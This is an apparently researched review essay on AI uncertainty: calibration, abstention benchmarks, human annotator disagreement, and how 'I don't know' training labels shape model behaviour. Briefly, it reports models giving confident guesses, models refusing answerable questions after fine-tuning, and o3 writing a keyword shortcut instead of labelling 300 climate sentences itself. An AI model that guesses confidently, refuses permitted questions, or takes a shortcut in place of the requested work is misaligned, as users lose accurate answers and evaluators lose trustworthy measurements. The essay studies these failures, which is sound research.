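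Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring with confidence targets still has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so a hedge gets no credit. A model trained this way could become very good at deciding when to abstain and still never hedge.

### The model that gives 60% to everything

The chief weakness of calibration as a goal is that a model can achieve it perfectly by giving 60% to every answer and being right 60% of the time. Such a uniform hedger gives the same number for the capital of France as for the lighthouse, so a reader learns how reliable it is overall but not which answer to trust more. The quiz contestant would accept all its answers and the mason would reject them all, and the percentages would help neither of them spot its mistakes.

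It is harder to get a good Brier score by hedging uniformly. For a perfectly calibrated model, the average penalty is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.24 for the uniform hedger. Another model might give 90% to half of its answers and 30% to the other half, and be right exactly that often in each group. It would also be right 60% of the time overall, with zero calibration error, but its average penalty would be 0.15. Its AUROC would be about 0.81, against 0.50 for the uniform hedger. Someone who thinks doubt should match the chance of being right can therefore answer the objection by asking for a good Brier score instead of a low calibration error.

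But to get that better score, a model must be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues doubt that models can do this reliably, partly because of published results on factual questions, many of them from older models such as GPT-4, in which AUROC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and calculated what it would lose by abstaining when its confidence was low, in order to cut its error rate to 5%.

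With an AUROC of 0.71, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. On 1,000 questions, that would mean withholding 390 of 750 right answers. At 0.85 the loss was about 28%, or 210 right answers, and it fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues know of no method that achieves this on questions that depend on stored knowledge. They argue that developers are often unwilling to give up so many right answers and so release models that guess.

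The simulation is a strong argument against relying on abstention, but a weaker one against stating probabilities. A model that gives an accurate probability with every answer doesn't have to withhold any. The mason who accepts only answers above 95% would still throw away many correct dates, because the probabilities don't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than before. But the quiz contestant could keep those dates, and the mason could use the probabilities to decide which dates to look up first.

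### How current models score

The most useful recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of difficult factual questions that penalises wrong guesses and lets models decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs it and publishes a net score from −100 to 100, in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues propose this scoring for a confidence target of 0.5.

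Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. By autumn 2026, it reported scores of 44 for GPT-6 Astra and 43 for Claude Fable 5.1 on the original version. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy. On the harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 as of about 1 November 2026, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

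Two models with similar net scores can behave very differently. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, out of those it didn't get right. Carbon's rate was 11%, which together with its net score means it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, 68%, and its net score implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. The last column of the table applies the three-point penalty for a target of 0.75 to the same answers.

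| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | about 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 2 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice if only right answers count, but Carbon is much better if errors are heavily penalized. The last column is probably unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have abstained more often if the instructions had mentioned a heavy penalty.

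A low hallucination rate alone is poor evidence of self-knowledge. On the original version of the benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a tiny model that can know few of the answers and must have declined to answer nearly all the other questions. On the newer version, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. Its net score was no higher than 46, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

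Carbon's results are harder to dismiss as caution. It answered more than half of the questions correctly and gave few wrong answers. Yona and colleagues thought this combination might be impossible when they looked at earlier models on a different test. But the published figures don't show how many of the declined questions Carbon could have answered correctly. To find out, someone would have to make it guess on those questions and count the correct answers.

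Developers can also change how often a model abstains without improving its judgement. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

These scores all measure abstention, so they don't show whether the answers a leading model gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) would not show this either, because it covers the model's performance in cases that users had flagged. Flagged cases are useful for studying errors, but calibration has to be measured on answers that nobody selected for seeming suspicious.

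### Doubtful answers and difficult questions

A model's chance of being right differs from the difficulty of the question, though the two are easy to confuse. If a model had learned the lighthouse date from the keeper's log, it could fairly call the question hard, but saying "I'm probably wrong" would be false. A model that confused the two would hedge on obscure facts it knows and sound too sure about popular questions it gets wrong.

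In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in November that the two are related in practice. They gave eight language models 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of models that got it wrong, leaving out the model under study so that its own errors couldn't affect the figure. Then they tested whether that model's signs of uncertainty could predict how the others did.

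One sign was inconsistency under rephrasing. Bao and colleagues presented each problem in seven ways, for example as a dialogue or in Chinese, and counted how often pairs of answers disagreed. They also measured the entropy of repeated answers, the length of the solution and the average entropy of the token probabilities. The table shows how well each measure ranked the problems by difficulty, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

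| Sign of uncertainty in one model | E2H-AMC | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency under rephrasing | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Entropy of repeated answers | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Length of the solution | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Average token entropy | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Models also tended to answer less consistently under rephrasing when questions were harder, in tests of reading comprehension, logical deduction and general knowledge. So a model's inconsistency is a rough guide to which questions other models tend to get wrong. It is a less certain guide to difficulty for people, because the models' error rates matched human-based difficulty ratings only moderately, with correlations of 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC. The difficulty rankings also depend on which models are used. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' rankings correlated at 0.85 on E2H-AMC but only 0.52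 on HARP.

Bao and colleagues then looked only at problems that the model under study had solved. Inconsistency under rephrasing still correlated with difficulty, at 0.55 on E2H-AMC and 0.42 on HARP. They take this as a sign that inconsistency carries information about difficulty beyond whether the model is correct.

One of their examples suggests a simpler explanation. Qwen3-8B correctly answered E to a problem about complex numbers that 75% of the models got wrong. Over the seven rephrasings, it answered E twice, answered A three times, and gave no usable answer twice, so it was right on three of the eight versions. Its chance of being right was below one half, and a good hedge would have reflected that. Restricting the analysis to correct answers doesn't remove lucky ones like this, so the remaining correlation may come largely from the model's own chance of failure. To isolate the effect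 of difficulty for other models, researchers would have to compare problems that the model solves equally often over many attempts.

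## The view that doubt should reflect disagreement among people

On a third view, a model's doubt should reflect how much informed people disagree. The first two views assume that a question has a right answer, but some questions may not have one. For example, historians might split evenly on whether electrifying the lighthouse at Skerrin Head was a mistake. A model that always gave the same verdict could state it without hedging and still be faithful, and its developers would have no answer key from which to calculate its chance of being right. Readers would then think that historians had settled the matter.

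The case for this view is strongest when the reader wants to know how other people will react. Someone who asks a chatbot whether an email sounds rude wants to know how the recipient will take it. If three colleagues in ten would be offended, the sender probably wants to hear that, even though most would not mind. People often disagree on such questions. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports a study in which about seven people rated the politeness of each of 3,718 work emails on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

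A single label hides how much annotators disagreed. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments that most annotators considered cyberbullying. Five people had labelled each comment as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe, and all five chose the same label for only 4.1% of them. If three people call a comment moderate and two call it severe, the majority label is "moderate", and a moderator who sees only that label can't tell that anyone disagreed.

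A model that follows this view can be certain that people disagree, so it doesn't have to sound unsure. "About a third of readers would find this rude" expresses the disagreement better than "I'm not sure".

### How calibration penalises a model that is right about people

Suppose 100 people read an email and 60 of them call it rude. Researchers would usually record the majority label, "rude", as the right answer. Now suppose a model gives "rude" a probability of 60%, and matches the split exactly on many other emails with 60–40 splits. Its top answer always agrees with the majority label, so its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is only 60%. The standard calibration error is the gap between the two, 0.40. To reduce that error to zero, the model would have to report 100% confidence, which would no longer reflect the 40 people who disagreed.

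*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) made this argument and showed the effect on real data. Baan and colleagues used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its creators picked sentence pairs that had divided an earlier group of five annotators. Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa, an older language model that they had fine-tuned to choose among the three labels, with an imaginary "oracle" that reports exactly how the 100 people split.

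| Model | Accuracy against the majority label | Calibration error | Average distance from the human split |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a fixed number, chosen to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. With this adjustment, RoBERTa looks almost perfectly calibrated. The oracle has the worst calibration error of the three, even though it matches the spread of people's answers on every item.

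One defence of the standard measure is that anyone who knows that 60 of the 100 people said "rude" should be 100% confident that the majority label is "rude". But the correct confidence then depends on how many annotators the researchers hired, even though the email and the risk of offending its recipient stay the same. If 60% of a large population would call the email rude, the majority of three randomly chosen annotators would say so 65% of the time, the majority of five 68% of the time, and the majority of 100 about 97% of the time.

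Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model with people item by item. Their strictest measure is half the sum of the gaps between the model's probability and the share of people for each label, shown as the distance in the last column of the table. A model that gives the majority label 100% on a 60/40 item is 0.40 away. They also suggest comparing how divided the model and the people are, measured by entropy, and checking whether the model ranks the labels in the same order as people do. However, a model that had the split backwards, at 40/60, would pass the entropy comparison, and a model at 99/1 would pass the ranking check.

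Since 100 people are only a sample, they also estimated a realistic good score. For each item, they drew 20 of the 100 votes and treated that small panel's split as a prediction. RoBERTa's errors on individual items were much larger than the panel's, even after temperature scaling.

Baan and colleagues' distance measure needs many labels per item. If people split 60/40 on an item but only one label is collected, a model that reports 60/40 is on average 0.48 away from the label, while one that reports 100% for the majority answer is only 0.40 away, so the overconfident model scores better. The measure is a proper scoring rule, as they call it, only when there are enough labels to show the true split. The Brier score gives the 60/40 report the better average score even with a single label.

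### Using one person's answer as the right one

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, reply that calibration is still worth measuring if researchers change what counts as correct. They check the model's answer against one person's label, drawn at random, instead of the majority label. If 60% of readers label a text "rude", a model that gives that label 60% has no calibration error, while a model that gives it 100% has an error of 0.40. The percentage then means the chance that the next reader would agree.

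Fitting a model to majority labels can make its confidence match individual people's labels less well. In an artificial example, people split 70/30 on one group of items and the rest were clear. Temperature scaling lowered the standard calibration error from 3.3% to 1.1%, but it raised the error against individual labels from 6.3% to 9.6% because it pushed the model towards certainty on the split items.

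On ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large's error against individual labels was 27.8% before any adjustment and 10.6% after ordinary temperature scaling. Tao and colleagues reduced it to 2.6% by fitting a more flexible adjustment to the full split of annotators' labels. Fitting a single temperature to one randomly chosen label per item did almost as well, at 2.8%. Developers can therefore make this correction without 100 annotators per item, as long as they have individual labels that haven't been merged into a vote.

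The new measure is still an average, so a model can satisfy it without knowing which items divide people. Suppose people agree unanimously on half the items and split 60/40 on the rest, and a model assigns the majority answer 80% probability every time. Individual labels match that answer 80% of the time overall, so the calibration error is zero, although the model is 20 points off on every item. This model is the uniform hedger again, and the item-by-item distance would reveal the error. Tao and colleagues address this problem by also reporting the Brier and logarithmic scores against the full split, which is close to what Baan and colleagues wanted.

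### Do models become less confident where people disagree?

This retraining and refitting would be unnecessary if models already lost confidence on items that people disagree about. Three studies from autumn 2026 suggest that they mostly don't, or do so only weakly.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 498 requests. Five people had scored the politeness of each request on a 25-point scale. Each model classified the requests and reported its confidence in each answer. The correlation between a model's confidence and the spread of the five scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. It would have been negative if the models were less confident when people disagreed more. Only the correlations for Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were statistically significant,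 and both models were slightly more confident about the requests that people disagreed more about.

This doesn't show that the models can't predict how people would split. Five scores give only a rough estimate of disagreement, which weakens any correlation. Ibrahim and Zaki also found that accuracy was almost unrelated to disagreement in the two models for which they give figures. A model whose confidence perfectly tracked its chance of matching the official label would therefore have been about as confident on divisive requests as on others. Nobody asked the models what share of people would find a request polite, and they might have done better on that question.

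Bisharat and colleagues got a similar result with cyberbullying. Their classifier's uncertainty picked out contested comments with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. The uncertainty of two general-purpose models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, correlated only weakly with disagreement about the comments (−0.10 and 0.15).

Adjusting a classifier's probabilities to fit the annotators' splits halved its Brier score, from 0.294 to 0.144. With only five labels per comment, sampling noise alone would leave a perfect model at about 0.07. But the classifier still detected contested comments no better than chance. The score can improve without better detection because annotators disagreed about nearly every comment, so a model that always spreads its probability over several grades will usually be close. The models that Bisharat and colleagues trained on the splits fitted three-against-two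 comments best and unanimous ones worst. A moderator could learn from these models that people tend to disagree about cyberbullying, but not which comments they disagree about.

Image classifiers often agree with one another on images that people label differently. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight classifiers with people on 10,000 tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 51 people. On 50.4% of the photographs, people gave more than one answer while all eight models gave the same one. The figure was 33.5% for a set of faces that people had labelled by emotion. The models' uncertainty rose somewhat with human disagreement, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.35 for the photographs and 0.41 to 0.55 for the faces.

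*Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) reported an earlier, more encouraging result. In three datasets, classifiers trained on majority votes gave the majority label a lower probability where annotators disagreed more. This doesn't quite show that the classifiers were unsure, because a classifier that confidently chose the minority's label would also give the majority label a low probability.

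Training a model on how annotators split may not help much when each item has only a few labels. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, tried this on hate speech, with at most five labels per post, and found that the model often stayed confident on posts that divided annotators. They then built a separate component to predict how a crowd would split, and made the main model abstain when its own probabilities were far from that prediction. On sentence pairs, where the component had learned from 100 labels per item, this worked better than existing abstention methods, but on hate speech it worked only about as well. In its basic form, the rule also lets a model answer when its probabilities match a predicted 60/40 split, without telling the user about the other 40%.

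### The doubt of experts

When evidence is contested, readers need the judgement of people who know it. The experts who write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, attach confidence levels to their findings. The level depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence and on how far experts agree. "Low confidence" can therefore mean that the evidence is thin or that experts dispute it, and it doesn't correspond to a particular probability.

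Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models could supply these levels. They took 300 sentences from ClimateX, a dataset of 8,094 sentences from recent IPCC reports. They hid the confidence level that originally ended each sentence in brackets, and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high.

| Who or what chose the level | Matched the experts |
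|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Three educated non-experts | 36.2% |
| A keyword program written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned on other ClimateX sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search | 89.3% |

The best model, working from memory, matched the experts about half the time. Nearly all the models tended to be overconfident, especially about claims in which the experts had low or medium confidence, where a warning matters most.

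Even 48.7% may overstate the model's knowledge of the evidence. o3 wrote the keyword program because it would not label 300 sentences one by one. The short program chose "high" for sentences containing "very likely", "medium" for "suggest" and "low" for "unlikely". It scored higher than the non-experts without using any climate science, so a model could get a good part of its score from wording alone.

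Lacombe and colleagues say the evidence from the search caused the jump to 89.3%. But the IPCC publishes its reports online with the confidence levels printed next to the sentences, and the study does not rule out that the search found those levels. A copied level would be a good answer for someone asking about one of those sentences, but it would show little about how the model handles the many claims that no panel has rated.

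Longer reasoning did not make up for a lack of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts on 41.7% of sentences with no reasoning, 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, 35.7% with a budget of 768 tokens, and 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576 tokens. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the early gain may be chance, but the later drop is less likely to be. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

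### When people disagree because some of them are wrong

Sometimes there is a right answer and people disagree because they don't know it. If the annotators who don't know when the light at Skerrin Head went electric had to guess, their answers would be spread across decades. A model that has learned the correct year should not hedge because their guesses differ, even if some of those guesses were in its training data.

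The photographs look like an example of this. The models were wrong on only eight of the 5,044 photographs where they were unanimous and the people split. Each photograph had answers from 51 people, so one careless answer was enough to count as a split. If every photograph were clear and each person slipped 2% of the time, all 51 would agree on about 36% of the photographs, which is how often they did agree. Random slips can't be the whole explanation, because the stray answers tended to name similar things, such as a horse instead of a deer. But someone who takes a blurry deer for a horse is still mistaken, and the models were probably right to be confident. The faces are less clear-cut, because the models' answers differed from the reference label on 103 of the 1,195 images, and a photograph may not be enough to tell what a person was feeling.

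When dermatologists disagree about whether a skin lesion is malignant, Tao and colleagues call the disagreement irreducible, but a biopsy can usually settle the question. Their tests don't help decide whether it is irreducible, because the tests used simulated dermatologists' labels. A patient should still hear about the disagreement, because it is a sign that the picture isn't enough and that the patient should have a biopsy.

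Researchers can look for ignorance by asking annotators how sure they are, but the results conflict. In *Emotion Ratings* (2021), annotators who saw emotion in a sentence that others called neutral tended to have low confidence. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), three people rated how subjective each text was, and their confidence was almost unrelated to how much they disagreed (a correlation of −0.09). They may have confidently applied different standards. Self-reports can't settle whether ignorance explains the disagreement, because people can be sure and wrong.

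Having the same person label an item twice is a better test of carelessness than recruiting more people. If someone gives different answers a month apart, at least some of the disagreement is noise. Adding annotators measures the split more precisely but doesn't explain it. If people slip 2% of the time, a thousand annotators would still show about 2% disagreement.

Researchers can use expert labels to test whether disagreement comes from ignorance. Since the historians agree on the year, readers learn nothing about the lighthouse from the annotators' scattered guesses. But if the historians have read everything available, still disagree about whether the change was a mistake, and give the same verdicts a month later, their disagreement is unlikely to come from ignorance or carelessness.

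Bisharat and colleagues decided against filtering workers by reliability because they thought it would impose a view about whose judgements are valid. A filter that discards annotators who often disagree with the rest can't distinguish a careless worker from one with a consistent minority opinion. Asking people to label the same items again avoids this problem, because it compares each person only with themselves.

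Expert labels are harder to use on questions of tone or offence, where it isn't obvious who the experts are. Bisharat and colleagues also examined a dataset of irony judgements in which men and women called about the same share of texts ironic, but the majority of men and the majority of women disagreed on 26% of the texts. Some of those disagreements could be due to chance if each group supplied only a few labels per text. Where they are real, "60% of people would find this ironic" is incomplete without a specified population, just as a difficulty figure is, and a single pooled percentage can misdescribe both groups.

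## What "I don't know" labels written by people teach a model

Annotators' ignorance of when the light at Skerrin Head went electric can affect what a model says about it, even though that ignorance is not evidence about the date. A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance needs example answers that do so. The obvious way to get them is to have people answer questions and write "I don't know" when they can't answer. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce those answers. But each label reflects what its writer knew, and the model may know more or less than the writer did.

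### Copying someone who knows more, or less

Alignment researchers were already making the following argument in 2021. Suppose the annotator who writes the example answers has the keepers' logs of every lighthouse open on the desk. This annotator writes "It was 1926" without a hedge, and is just as firm about all the other lighthouses. The model sees the questions and answers but never the logs. When it meets a lighthouse that was not in the examples, the best imitation it can manage is an average over what the log might contain:

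P(*x*) = Σ P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*), summed over every possible *h*

Here *x* is the answer's text, *h* is the information the annotator had and the model lacks, and P(*h*) is the probability the model gives to each possibility. For Skerrin Head those probabilities are 0.70 for 1926, 0.15 for 1924, 0.10 for 1931 and 0.05 for 1919. An annotator who had read 1924 in the log would have written "It was 1924", so the model writes that 15% of the time and "It was 1926" 70% of the time. It never writes "I'm not sure", because the annotator wouldn't have written that, whichever year was in the log.

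A model that samples from this average picks one of the four years at random and writes as if it had just read that year in the log. Comparing its answers across 20 conversations would reveal its uncertainty, but no single answer would express it. The model is imitating well, which is what it was trained to do. A larger network would have the same problem wherever the annotator still had information that the network lacked.

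The gap between annotator and model can also be one of skill. An annotator who is quick at mental arithmetic might use a calculator only for hard sums. A model that copies this habit but is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely, even though both saw the same sum. Developers could in principle put everything the annotator knows into the prompt, but in practice they would forget something, and the omission would show up only as a confident guess.

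Copying someone who knows less has the opposite effect. Only 10% of the ordinary annotators know the Skerrin Head date, so 90% of their honest answers to questions like this one would be "I don't know". A model that imitated them perfectly would say the same 90% of the time and give 1926 only 7% of the time (0.10 × 0.70), although it would give that year 70% of the time if it weren't imitating them. This is usually less dangerous than a confident guess, but it withholds an answer that may well be right. It also makes the model look more ignorant than it is, which matters to anyone measuring its abilities.

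John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar account in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley. As The Decoder reported, he compared a network's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads from the graph. If the graph includes the fact that *Star Wars* is science fiction, an example question about its genre teaches the model to output what it knows. If the Han Solo spin-off film is missing from the graph, an example that correctly gives its title teaches the model to produce a title whether it knows one or not. An "I don't know" label can also train a model to withhold a fact it has. The people who write the labels usually can't tell which facts the model has, so they can't avoid either mistake.

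Schulman proposed using example answers to show the model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit an error, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. He acknowledged that human feedback is an imprecise way to teach this, because raters reward what sounds right and may not have the information to check it. The reward models of the time also learned only which of two answers was better, not by how much.

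### How many answers go wrong

Suppose annotators know the answers to 90% of a set of questions, the model knows 60%, and whether the annotators know an answer is independent of whether the model does. If the model learns to answer and abstain on the same questions as the annotators, the questions divide as follows.

| | Model knows the answer | Model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators know | 54%: right answer | 36%: confident guess |
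| Annotators don't know | 6%: needless "I don't know" | 4%: deserved "I don't know" |

The model should abstain on 40% of the questions but abstains on only 10%, and more than half of those abstentions are misplaced. It is a strong assumption that what the annotators know is independent of what the model knows, but relaxing it helps only a little. If the annotators knew everything the model knows, the model would no longer abstain needlessly, but it would still guess confidently on 30% of the questions, because it would abstain on only 10% when it should abstain on 40%.

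The problem is reversed when a model knows more than its annotators. If the model knows 90% of the answers and the annotators know 60%, confident guesses fall to 6% and needless abstentions rise to 36%. Today's leading models probably know more trivia than most people who might label it, so human labels on general knowledge are now more likely to cause needless abstentions than confident guesses. Annotators may still know much more about a company's internal procedures or a patient's history, so the same set of labels could also make the model guess too confidently on those subjects.

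### The same number of labels in different places

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether it matters which questions get "I don't know" labels. They used Meta's Llama 2 7B and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 12 answers from the model for each question and called a question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model in three ways.

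| Example answers | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed without regard to familiarity | "I don't know" at much the same rate throughout |

The last two rows had the same number of "I don't know" labels, so the difference between them came from whether the labels were on questions unfamiliar to this particular model.

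Kang and colleagues explain the result by what is easy for a model to learn. A model has useful associations for familiar questions, so it can learn to produce each correct answer. It has few for unfamiliar questions, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning the overall mix of answers that such questions receive. They call this a "blind guess", and the model falls back on it when it meets a new unfamiliar question. It therefore makes up a name or a date if the mix consists of names and dates, but answers "I don't know" if that was the answer given in training.

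A multiple-choice experiment shows that the mechanism doesn't depend on honesty. Kang and colleagues arranged the training data so that the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On familiar test questions, the model tended to predict the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

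The blind guess also explains the percentages in the 90–60 example. If the annotators' ignorance is independent of the model's, 10% of the model's unfamiliar examples are labeled "I don't know" and 90% have an answer. The model then guesses on 90% of the 40% it doesn't know, which is 36% of all questions, and abstains on 10% of the 60% it knows, which is 6%. Real annotators would probably do somewhat better, because facts that few people know also tend to be rare in training text. If all their "I don't know" labels fell on questions the model didn't know either, a quarter of its unfamiliar examples would have that label, and it would abstain on about a quarter of unfamiliar questions and almost never on familiar ones.

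The harm may also depend on temperature, since Kang and colleagues looked at sampled responses. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% on every question. On an unfamiliar question, the other 90% may be spread over dozens of names, each below 10%. At a temperature of zero, the model would then answer "I don't know", while on a familiar question it would give the right answer, which would be by far the most likely. So badly placed labels might still produce sensible abstentions in a system that always takes the most likely token. Running one fine-tuned model both with sampling and at a temperature of zero would show how much this helps.

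### Rewards instead of labels

Kang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. In one version, abstaining cost 3 points as well. In the other it cost nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns on average:

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

When abstaining also scores −3, answering is better for any *p* above zero, so the model should always guess. When abstaining scores zero, answering is better only if its average score, 5*p* − 3, is positive, which requires *p* above 0.6. The lighthouse model's answer of 1926, with a 0.55 chance of being right, would average −0.25, so the model should say "I don't know". This is the confidence target that Kalai and colleagues proposed, set at 60% because a wrong answer loses one and a half times as many points as a right one gains.

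As questions became less familiar, models trained with the first reward guessed more often, and those trained with the second abstained more often. Both changes are in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but they don't show that the models switched at 60%. A model could do well under the second reward by abstaining whenever a question looks unfamiliar, without estimating its chance of being right.

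Before the reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" 40% of the time, so there were plenty of abstentions to reward. This fits Schulman's account, in which the model learns the phrase from examples and learns when to use it from rewards.

Developers can compute this kind of reward without finding out what the model knows, but they need an answer key. For long answers, they often train a second network, a reward model, to estimate the score. That network has gaps in its own knowledge, so the same problem recurs. For biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and another on answers written by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. The same automatic fact-checker labelled both sets of answers.

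GPT-3.5's answers could include true claims that the smaller reward model could not check, and training on these answers led it to score unfamiliar claims far too high. The other reward model was trained on answers from Llama 2 7B, in which unfamiliar claims were rarely true, so it learned to give such claims lower scores. The table gives the share of true facts in the final models' writing.

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
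|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus rewards learned from GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Plus rewards learned from Llama 2 7B's answers | 64% | 80% |

So examples that somebody else wrote can mislead a model even when the labels on them are accurate.

### Labels built from the model's own answers

If annotators can't see what a model knows, developers can test the model first and write the labels to match. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B Chat each TriviaQA question ten times. They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right, as they were for 45% of the test questions. The label for a known question was one of the model's own correct answers, and the label for the rest was a stock sentence saying that the question was beyond its knowledge.

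The table shows the share of all test questions that the model then either answered correctly or refused when it didn't know the answer.

| Method | Right answers | Deserved refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| Direct preference optimization | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

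Supervised fine-tuning raised the total but made the model refuse many questions it could answer. Of the questions it had previously answered correctly ten times out of ten, it now refused 43%, which amounts to 19.2% of all the questions. Yona and colleagues expect this kind of loss from any answer-or-abstain training when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. Direct preference optimization recovered much of the loss, probably because its training pairs included known questions for which a right answer was preferred to a refusal. But it also made the model refuse fewer of the questions it didn't know.

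Some of the caution comes from the rule for writing labels, because different rules can give the same model different labels for the same question. Suppose 1926 is correct and the lighthouse model gives it with probability 0.70. The chance of ten right answers in a row is about 3%, so Cheng and colleagues' rule would almost certainly label the question "I don't know". Kang and colleagues' rule allows up to six wrong answers in 12, so it would count the question as familiar about 96% of the time. A developer who draws and grades a single answer would call the question known 70% of the time.

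Labels for borderline questions therefore depend partly on luck. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) left most of these questions out. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer correctly, kept only the quarter of the training questions on which the probe was most confident, and used its predictions as labels. Compared with labels based on grading the model's answers, these labels raised a TriviaQA score that combines helpful answers with justified abstentions from 74.4 to 77.1 out of 100 for Llama 3 8B and from 75.0 to 77.6 for Qwen3 8B. The gains are small, but they came from greatly reducing label noise without adding new knowledge.

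Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested Schulman's claim about facts missing from the graph in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and counted a fact as unknown if the model failed to produce it in 170 attempts. When half of the training examples were unknown facts with their correct answers, the model learned those facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it memorised them, it got more of the other questions wrong, including types of question that weren't in the training data. Test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after the model had memorised all the training examples.

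This partly supports Schulman. The unknown facts did reduce accuracy, but only late in training. At the best stopping point, the model had learned few of them, and removing them from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy. However, accuracy doesn't measure willingness to guess. In both cases the model attempted every question without once answering "I don't know", so even at the best stopping point it was wrong 57% of the time.

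Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". The model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all the questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Long training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions it answered, which suggests that memorising unfamiliar facts had caused the harm, rather than the unfamiliar questions themselves.

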